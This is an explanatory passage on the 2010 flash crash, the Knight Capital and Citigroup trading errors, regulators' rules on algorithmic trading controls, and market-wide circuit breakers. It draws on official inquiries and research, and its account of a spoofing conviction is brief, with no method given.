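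Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of those contracts, while the algorithm was still selling. The E-Mini fell about 3% in under four minutes. Then, with few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts quickly among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato.

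At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the morning's level. The fund's algorithm alone had been selling an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute, so without new buyers it would have used up those orders in less than 25 seconds.

At that moment the exchange's computer stopped trading for five seconds under a safeguard called Stop Logic. It detects cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic pauses the market when a cascade would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, or $300 a contract. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the matching engine did not pair them. An auction then set a new starting price, as one did at the start of every trading day.

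Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop.

The price recovered even though the fund was still selling. Its algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, at more than twice its earlier pace.

### Shares at one cent

A second crisis, in individual shares, came a little later. Many market makers had programmed their trading systems to pause quoting when prices moved beyond set limits. The pauses gave people time to check whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges might cancel its trades. Some firms then resumed trading by hand, but they could watch only a fraction of the stocks their programs had covered. Brokers that usually filled small customers' orders in-house sent many of them to the exchanges, where few buyers were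 left.

Some orders then reached stub quotes. Exchange rules required market makers to keep a bid and an offer posted at all times, but didn't say how close to the market price they had to be. A market maker who didn't want to trade could bid one cent and offer at nearly $100,000. Nobody expected these quotes to trade, but for a few minutes they were the best prices available in some stocks, and market orders traded against them. Accenture, a consulting company whose shares had been worth about $40, traded at one cent. A few other stocks traded at around $100,000.

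Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Such trades were rare, though, and more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The duty to quote had failed in 1987 because some specialists ran out of money or nerve. In 2010 market makers could satisfy the rule with useless quotes, known as stub quotes. The SEC approved a ban on them that November. Nobody had a duty to quote in the E-Mini.

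### Why following volume can go wrong

Trading a fixed share of volume is usually sensible, because a busy market tends to have more buyers and a large order is easier to hide there. The method relies on volume as a measure of how much the market can absorb.

Volume, though, measures how often contracts change hands, not how many end up with buyers who want to keep them. Suppose the fund sells one contract to A, who sells it to B, who sells it to C, all within a second. The recorded volume is three contracts. If C also wants to get rid of the contract, it still has no lasting buyer, but the algorithm will sell more in response to all three trades.

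Let E be the number of contracts per minute that would trade without the fund, s the number the algorithm sells, and k the number of extra times that fast traders pass on each contract it sells. Total volume is E + s(1 + k), and the algorithm sells 9% of it:

s = 0.09 × [E + s(1 + k)]

Rearranging gives the steady rate of selling:

s = 0.09E / [1 − 0.09(1 + k)]

With an invented E of 10,000 contracts a minute, the results are:

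| Extra times each contract changes hands (k) | Algorithm's sales per minute once steady |
|---|---|
| 0 | 989 |
| 4 | 1,636 |
| 8 | 4,737 |
| 10 | 90,000 |

Above about 10.1 there is no steady rate, and sales keep growing until the order is finished. The formula has the same form as the one for 1987, but with volume in place of falling prices.

The last row of the table is an overestimate, because the algorithm looked back over a full minute and would need time to speed up. Starting from nothing with k at 10, it would be selling about 11,000 contracts a minute after 13 minutes. In a real market, k also wouldn't stay constant. But the sketch shows why an algorithm that works well with patient buyers can be dangerous with fast resellers, even with the same 9% target.

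A price limit or a cap on contracts sold per minute would have broken the loop. The floor brokers who once worked big orders would probably have stopped, or at least slowed down, when the only bidders were those who had sold a moment earlier. The fund company had handed over the decision to slow or stop along with the routine work of entering orders.

### What 15,000 accounts did

The CFTC could see every completed E-Mini trade and the account behind it. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used these records in *The Flash Crash* to compare 6 May with the three days before. The official narrative drew on an early version of their work, so the two are not independent.

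They sorted accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the three earlier days and kept its net position very small relative to its trading. At the close, for instance, that position could average no more than 5% of its daily volume. The 16 busiest intermediaries were classed as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. "Fundamental" buyers and sellers finished the day with a net position of at least 15% of what they had traded, which is typical of investors who plan to keep their positions. Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts were small traders. Everyone else was "opportunistic", a group that probably included many arbitrageurs.

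| Category | Accounts, 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The high-frequency traders' share of volume fell, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded far more contracts than usual. A draft of the same study (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) put their total for the day at 1,455,000 contracts.

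They held very few of those contracts for long. The 16 accounts together never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never went beyond 1,500. While the price was falling on 6 May, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Even at their largest positions, the intermediaries could have taken less than a fifth of that. The opportunistic traders took most of it, probably because many of them were selling shares at the same time, and those sales spread the fall to New York.

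Trading volume made the market look very liquid that afternoon, but anyone who knew how little risk the most active traders were ever willing to hold would have been much more worried.

Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour during the crash, by comparing the change in each group's holdings with the change in price, second by second. Normally, when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible move, high-frequency traders bought about 31 contracts in that second and market makers sold about 15. High-frequency traders were trading in the direction of the price move, unlike the market makers, who traded against it as in the textbook account.

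During the fall, the high-frequency traders' figure hardly changed. The market makers' figure shrank to about one contract, so they had almost stopped trading against price moves within the same second.

This result shows that the fast programs mostly traded the E-Mini as they did every day, contrary to the popular story that they panicked or all switched off. They tended to trade just before the price moved. On 3–5 May they made 34% of all aggressive sales (those that take a waiting bid), but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped. On 6 May the pattern was the same but weaker, at 26% and 39%. Trading this way costs slower traders a little on a normal day, but on 6 May the fast programs were selling into an order book with hardly any bids left.

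The study could easily have missed a moderate change in behaviour, because price changes explained only 2 to 4% of the second-by-second changes in holdings and the fall lasted just 808 seconds. It also provides little evidence about shares, where many firms certainly did withdraw.

### How much did the fund's order explain?

According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed argued in its defence that its 75,000 contracts were a small part of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbed orders of that size easily. The first argument is weak because most of that volume came from traders passing contracts back and forth, which is also why the algorithm's target was weak. Measured by the net change in one trader's position, the order was the largest in the E-Mini that year.

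The order was probably necessary for a crash that afternoon, but it needed a market that was already thin. Kyle and Obizhaeva, who attributed about half of the 1987 crash to portfolio insurance, calculate that an order this size should have lowered the price by about 0.6%, but the price fell 5.1%. They think the speed of the selling explains much of the gap, which fits with the company's earlier sale of the same size over five hours. The price also recovered after 2:45, even though the algorithm was selling faster.

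The data company Nanex went further and argued that the fund never used marketable orders, which trade immediately against waiting bids. If the fund had only waited for buyers, it could hardly have pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, studied the fund's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders. Kirilenko and colleagues cite this finding against Nanex.

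### Sarao, slow data and scattered markets

Almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. He had entered large sell orders a little above the market price and used a program that kept moving them away before anyone could accept. Entering orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing. Other traders see what looks like a lot of supply and lower their prices. According to the CFTC, on 6 May his orders sometimes made up 20 to 29% of the sell orders in the E-Mini book. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing.

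Sarao's orders may well have helped to push prices down and scare off buyers in the hours before the crash, but they are unlikely to have triggered it. He switched the program off at about 2:40, five minutes before the low, and he had used similar tactics on many days when the market didn't crash. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected his influence, because they had records only of completed trades and he cancelled nearly all of these orders. This is a serious gap in the best data on the crash, because an order can change what other traders do even if it is never filled.

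Nanex also blamed "quote stuffing", arguing that some firms were sending floods of orders and cancellations to slow their competitors down. The regulators' staff found delays in the combined public price feed, especially for New York's stocks, and some firms stopped trading partly because they no longer trusted the prices they were receiving. But most of the fastest firms bought data directly from the exchanges, and the staff concluded that delays had not caused the crash. Oddities in the feeds coincided closely with the start of the crash and with the recovery, but the timing alone doesn't show whether they made traders withdraw or whether the rush of trading produced them.

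The fragmentation of US share trading is a better-supported explanation, at least for what happened to individual stocks. By 2010 a company's shares could trade on many competing venues, each with its own order book. Madhavan (2012), as summarised by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that trading was unusually fragmented in the exchange-traded funds that traded at stub quotes. A seller could reach the lowest bids in one book while someone was still bidding a reasonable price in another.

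That can't explain the E-Mini's fall, because it traded on only one system. But fragmentation could have affected it indirectly. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If so, sellers in Chicago lost access to buyers in New York, much as they had on the afternoon of 19 October 1987.

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, although some explanations are better than others. The fund's order and the intermediaries' small capacity account for most of the fall in the futures. Withdrawn quotes, stub quotes and fragmentation account for the trades in shares at one cent. The case that Sarao or slow data did more than contribute is weak.

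### Pausing one exchange and pausing them all

The exchanges handled the fall in three ways. In Chicago, Stop Logic halted the E-Mini for five seconds. The New York Stock Exchange switched individual stocks into the slower mode of its Hybrid Market, while its electronic rivals kept matching orders.

New York's record looks best when measured by cancelled trades. But an exchange that slows down alone can push the problem onto others. Suppose a stock was trading at $40 and buyers in New York are still bidding $38. New York goes into slow mode, and while that lasts, the rules let other exchanges ignore its bid. A seller in a hurry sends a market order to an electronic exchange where the only bid left is a stub quote of one cent, and the shares sell at that price.

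The regulators' preliminary report, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, included the hypothesis that New York's slow mode had made the situation worse, and the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, blamed "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges". The slow mode protected customers whose orders stayed in New York, but it may have hurt some whose orders went elsewhere. It is hard to say how many of the bad trades this explains.

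Chicago's pause had an advantage over New York's because all E-Mini trading took place on one system, so sellers had nowhere else to sell the same contract. The pause gave buyers time to notice that the price was low and stopped the hot-potato trading that was making the fund's algorithm sell faster. Five seconds was long enough because most of the traders who mattered were programs.

The pause may have ended the crash. The price had fallen 1.7% in the 15 seconds before it and started to recover shortly after. But nobody can test whether buyers would have come back at about the same price without the pause.

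The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash did not halt trading. The Dow fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, and the first threshold was 10%. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading so late in the day. After the flash crash, regulators adopted price bands that cover each stock on every exchange at once.

### Which trades stood

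That evening the stock exchanges agreed to cancel every trade at a price at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price and let all the others stand. Nobody had announced the 60% figure in advance, and it produced some strange results.

Two hypothetical investors each own 100 shares of a stock trading at $40, with stop-loss orders that become market orders if the price falls to $36. When the price drops, one order goes through at $17. That is 57.5% below the earlier price, so the trade stands and the investor loses $2,300. The other order goes through at one cent. The exchanges cancel that trade, so the second investor gets back shares worth about $40 each and ends up better off despite selling at a lower price.

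Cancellation could also cause losses for people who bought when nobody else would. Suppose a stock was at $40 at 2:40, and a trader later bought 100 shares at $15 and resold them a minute later at $25, for a profit of $1,000. The exchanges cancel the purchase because it was 62.5% below the 2:40 price, but the sale stands because it was only 37.5% below. The trader now owes 100 shares, has to buy them at $40, and loses $1,500.

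Firms knew during the crash that their trades might be cancelled afterwards, and they cited this as one reason for not trading. The rule for correcting bad prices therefore kept away some of the buyers who could have prevented them. In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades, including 30% for events that affect more than 20 stocks, so traders could at least work out beforehand which trades were safe.

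Small investors with stop-loss orders were probably the clearest losers. Schapiro said in a speech that September that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders in half an hour. She calculated that they would have lost more than $200 million if they had sold at 10% below the closing price, but the 10% was only an illustration, so the total is very rough. The fund that started the selling also did badly, selling all of its last 40,000 contracts below the price at which the market settled a few minutes later.

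### Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016

On 15 October 2014 something similar happened in US Treasury bonds, one of the most liquid markets in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and recovered, with no obvious news. U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, examined both bonds and futures. As in 2010, trading volume was very high while the order book was thin. InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015) reported that banks cut back their market making in a six-minute window and for a while offered few or no bids, while high-frequency firms kept trading but sent some orders that cancelled each other out. FIA (2015), a trade association that represents such firms, replied that they had continued to provide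 liquidity with tight spreads. Both accounts can be true, because a spread can be narrow even when very little can be traded at either price. The inquiry found no large seller to blame. Its staff wrote that their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause", in a passage quoted by Proskauer's *Regulators Fail to Identify Cause of Abnormal US Treasury Trading* (2015), and they could not explain why volume had stayed so high.

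Sterling fell about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, then quickly recovered most of the loss. The first leg of the fall lasted roughly eight seconds, by the timings in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*. The official inquiry, the Bank for International Settlements' *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), also found several causes rather than one. Few sterling dealers were working at that hour. Banks that had sold options on the pound had to sell pounds as it fell, for the same reason that portfolio insurers had to sell futures, and stop-loss orders added to the selling. Chris Salmon of the Bank of England stressed in *Market Functioning* (2017) that both human and automated traders had withdrawn. The order book began to refill about 150 seconds after the first sharp move, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018),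 a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. The Chicago exchange paused its sterling futures during the fall, as it had paused the E-Mini in 2010. This time the pause may have made things worse, because the pound kept trading elsewhere and some dealers who relied on the futures for a reference price apparently stopped quoting when they lost it.

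## Knight Capital and Citigroup: errors that controls did not stop

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital traded billions of dollars of shares that nobody at the firm had meant to trade, and Citigroup's London broker made a similar mistake on 2 May 2022. By contrast, the fund company whose order helped set off the flash crash had intended to sell 75,000 contracts. Knight and Citigroup had both left it to programs to split up orders and send them to market. Both also had controls for catching bad orders, and some of those controls worked.

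### A retired program on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to exchanges until each parent was complete. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

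Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code so that another application could use it, but did not test Power Peg afterwards. After the change, Power Peg could still start an order but had no code to stop trading when the order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" ran the new code on servers that had it, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

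SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys 100 at a time. The seven updated servers stop after the tenth purchase, but the eighth server keeps buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that such orders were complete but did not send that information to the router.

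From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails included the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The wording might have reassured anyone who did, but 97 messages about a program that Knight had retired nine years earlier probably should have prompted someone to investigate.

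### Forty-five minutes

Over about 45 minutes, the old code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no single trade would have looked odd. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

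Knight's orders also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the volume. Some people who traded those stocks got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

The unwanted positions collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit. They reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so at an even pace the account would have passed its limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

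Senior staff could see positions building up in the account from the opening of the market. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, a natural guess because the new program had started that morning. Orders with the reused flag kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving its staff no guidance on when to do that.

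The SEC listed several simple precautions that could have prevented the episode, such as having a second person check the installation or retesting Power Peg in 2005. These are easy to identify in hindsight, and preventing the next fault would probably have required a different precaution. An automatic cap on the firm's total position would have limited the damage from almost any fault in the router.

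Knight could have learned this in October 2011, when one of its market-making desks accidentally quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders. One of its trading groups had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when losses passed a limit, but the router had no such control.

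### From $58 million to $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London broker received a request to sell futures on a world share index. A trader planned to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of continental European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024).

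A tool for building such baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order-entry system, which had one field for the dollar value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the size, but looked at only one of several fields that showed it. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was missing that morning, so the system used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

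A warning box then opened with 711 messages, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which cancelled an order and could not be overridden by the trader. There were 65 of these, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. One soft block applied to baskets worth over $100 million, but without the price feed it could only show a message, at the bottom of the list, that the total "cannot be found".

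The box had two buttons, one to override all the soft warnings and one to cancel everything. The trader chose to override. A final box then correctly showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

The FCA's figures show where the orders ended up. The dollar amounts are rounded, so they do not quite add up.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
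| Hard blocks cancelled orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The seven rejections were partly luck, since they resulted from missing data and from markets closed for the holiday. A limit on how fast orders were generating messages, not a check on their size, appears to have caused most of the 242 suspensions. A control designed for size errors would have taken effect before any shares were sold.

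Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the orders, mainly because the trader had picked an algorithm that spreads an order over the day. The PRA explains that such an algorithm sizes its child orders by how much has usually traded at that time of day. That avoided the feedback loop that sped up the fund's selling in 2010 and gave Citigroup almost 14 minutes to notice the error.

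An index of continental European shares still fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with the orders, but Citigroup was selling in 13 countries at once, so its orders probably contributed substantially to the fall. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Who noticed, and how

Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to watch for errors like this. The team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on scheduled leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the order went through, it had handed the job to a team that mostly looked after outside clients. That second team received 284 alerts about very large orders and passed none of them on. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why.

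The second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts. The team emailed about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It got no answer and followed up four hours later.

According to the PRA, the trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed a position of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader traced the error to the order and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts.

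People made the first mistake in both cases, and at Citigroup a person also ended the episode. That is some support for keeping people involved, but their role matters. Knight's senior staff and Citigroup's monitors had to notice something unusual among a great many signals, and did badly. The Citigroup trader missed the error on the first look because a wrong number happened to match what the trader expected. The trader caught it on the second look because the screen plainly didn't match the expected position of about $1.1 billion.

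### Why a warning is not a limit

The trader who made the mistake also overrode the soft blocks. A trader who believes an order is worth $58 million will tend to read a warning about its size as a fault in the warning system, especially on a morning when the data feed is down. A hard limit stops the order whatever the trader believes. To get an order past it, the trader has to persuade someone else, who probably hasn't made the same mistake.

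Frequent warnings also lose their effect. As an invented example, suppose a desk gets warnings on 1,000 orders a year and one of those orders is a real error. A trader who overrides every warning unread will save a lot of time and be wrong only once. In November 2020 another Citigroup trader had closed the same kind of box without acting on a message that turned out to matter. The loss was minor, and the trader said the box came up often because of problems with data and price limits.

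In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate in this order-entry system and others. They warned that mistaken orders might get through and "potentially cause market disruption", as happened on 2 May 2022.

Hard limits can also fail, most obviously when they apply to the wrong quantity. Citigroup's system had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock. The $444 billion in orders was spread across 349 stocks, an average of less than $1.3 billion each, so most of the orders passed. Knight's trades of about 100 shares would have passed almost any limit on single orders. The total was absurd in both cases, but the system that failed had no automatic limit on it.

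Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The London desk got one 11 days after the accident. It would have cancelled the whole order, but it would still allow a basket worth $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader meant to sell. The firm also cut the limit for each stock to $250 million, so fewer such errors would get through. Any limit high enough for ordinary business will always let some mistakes through, and for those a firm still needs warnings that people read.

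Limits also become outdated. One automatic control at Citigroup suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order was placed. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the limit to 15%, which was reasonable at the time. Nobody reviewed the limit again until after the accident, and the control suspended only eight orders that day.

Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another Citigroup desk changed a limit on the size of electronic quotes about 985 times, without knowing that they needed approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but an automatic limit offers little more protection than a warning if traders can change it themselves.

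Software changes can remove a limit that no one meant to remove. In 2021 Citigroup's technicians switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a bug also disabled the control that caught repeated orders. That May the router generated more than a million child orders for one stock, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it. The monitoring staff got no alert because the disabled control would have sent it. Knight had broken Power Peg in much the same way in 2005, by moving code that Power Peg depended on.

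### The rules on firms

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and covers both their own orders and those that customers send through their connection. The broker must have automatic controls that block any order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also have controls against orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

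The main parts of the rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, but their assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The staff did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than stating that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error but still treated the certificate as defective.

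Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss, so it can't have added much to the incentive to improve controls.

The EU's main law on investment markets, MiFID II, and a set of detailed standards under it called RTS 6 go further into how firms build and run their programs. Britain has kept similar duties since leaving the EU. A firm that trades by algorithm must, among other things:

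- test its systems before using them and after any substantial change, including against the exchange's own system;
- block orders automatically when they exceed limits on price, value, volume or number of messages, and stop a strategy that keeps repeating itself;
- have a kill switch that can cancel all its unfilled orders at once;
- have both the trader and an independent risk team watch its trading as it happens;
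- assess its own compliance every year.

A kill switch would have helped Knight a great deal, because its staff knew early that something was wrong. It would have been less useful to Citigroup before 9:07, because nobody had yet connected the falling market with the firm's own orders. Testing would have helped both firms, but only if it followed an order through the whole chain of systems. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested each system separately, so the tests could not show what happened when a bad order passed from one to the next.

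Under both sets of rules, the firm that sends the order is responsible for it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, explains what this means in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm that lets clients trade directly through its connection must apply its own limits to their orders, even if the clients have limits too.

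This gives the firm a strong reason to understand what it is running, since it cannot blame the supplier. But it doesn't guarantee that the firm will act in time. According to the PRA, supervisors had repeatedly raised concerns about Citigroup's controls since 2018. In August 2020 they wrote to firms across the market about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup's own review in March 2021 found weaknesses on all 11 issues supervisors had raised and listed 59 things to fix. The London desk still had no basket limit 14 months later, although Citigroup had completed much of the other work by then, which the PRA acknowledged.

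The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Together the fines exceeded Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was smaller than its loss. Fines that exceed the loss seem better, because a firm's own loss leaves out the harm to investors who happened to sell while its orders were pushing prices down.

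### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) reported on ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls to check orders before they reached the market, and many ran these controls on an internal server that every order had to pass through. This is safer than running the controls inside the trading program, where a fault could disable them.

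Most of the weaknesses were in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for them. At some, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who built them. Some firms that used outside algorithms poorly understood how their suppliers had developed them, and some tested against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA required formal promises of improvement from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), released in reply to a public request.

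These findings are encouraging, but the review covered only ten firms and began with their own assessments. The FCA then asked for data and met the firms. Knight had also assessed its own controls and found them adequate. It had no written procedure for installing code, a gap that can look like a paperwork problem before something goes wrong.

The flash crash of May 2022 in the Nordic markets prompted ESMA and the national regulators to carry out a wider review in 2024. It found that most firms had built automatic controls into their trading, but that practice varied and was "not always robust". The non-binding guidance that followed in February 2026 deals with several of the faults at Citigroup and Knight. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. Traders should have to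 take a deliberate step to dismiss a soft block, such as retyping the order's details, and repeated soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading.

Firms should apply limits to parent orders as well as child orders, and check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. ESMA's reason is the risk of "loops of the executing algorithm", a description that fits Power Peg. ESMA also suggests writing hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible. Citigroup's 2021 bug is a good reason to keep at least one more limit outside the algorithm.

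FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, still included market access in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* summarises FINRA's advice as keeping pre-trade limits suited to the firm's business and documenting any changes made during the day. Citigroup's 15% threshold suggests that firms should also record when a temporary change is due to end.

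ESMA's guidance also covers AI. Firms should set limits that account for the full range of signals a learned model might produce, even when an older program turns those signals into orders. They should also watch for small retrainings that together change a model's behaviour, even if none is large enough to require a new test. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so a firm's duties come mainly from the rules for ordinary execution algorithms.

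## Trading halts: New York in 2015, China in 2016, New York in 2020

Limits and kill switches, which stop one firm's orders, would have helped Knight and Citigroup. A trading halt stops everyone's orders, and trading usually restarts with an auction, as it did after the five-second futures pause in May 2010.

Even a pause that short can interrupt programs that are reacting to each other. A longer halt gives people time to look for news, check for errors, raise cash and decide whether a low price is a bargain. But people who need to sell can't, and investors who see a halt coming may sell early to avoid being stuck. Economists have long disagreed about which effect matters more. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) cites a 1991 argument that halts help by giving traders more information, and a 1994 argument that they make prices less stable because people trade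 earlier.

### Choosing a threshold by trial and error

In 1988 US exchanges adopted circuit breakers that stopped all share trading when the Dow fell by a set number of points. The history below comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from several large trading and investment firms.

| In force from | Fall that stopped trading | Length of halt |
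|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 Dow points (12% or 19%) | One or two hours |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 Dow points (5.4% or 8.5%) | 30 or 60 minutes |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% of the Dow | Up to one hour, up to two hours, or the rest of the day, depending on the time |
| 2013 | 7%, 13% or 20% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |

The percentages in the first two rows were accurate when the exchanges chose the point thresholds, but as the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point drop of only 4.54% stopped trading at 2:36 p.m., the first halt under these rules. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered the other threshold and closed the market for the day.

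SEC staff later pointed out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and that there was little sign of buyers running out. Many in the industry thought traders had sold faster after the restart because another, longer halt was so close. The exchanges responded by setting much wider thresholds, which were later too wide to stop the flash crash.

The present rule is roughly a compromise between those two experiences. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below its previous close before 3:25 p.m., all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes, at most once a day for each threshold. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

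### Limit Up-Limit Down, step by step

A market-wide halt is no help if one company's shares trade at a cent while the index is down 5%. Since the flash crash, US exchanges have also used a procedure called Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps each share or exchange-traded fund within a moving price range. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how it works during the normal trading day:

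1. Start with a reference price, normally the day's opening price. After that, use the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, but change the reference only if the new average is at least 1% away from the old one.
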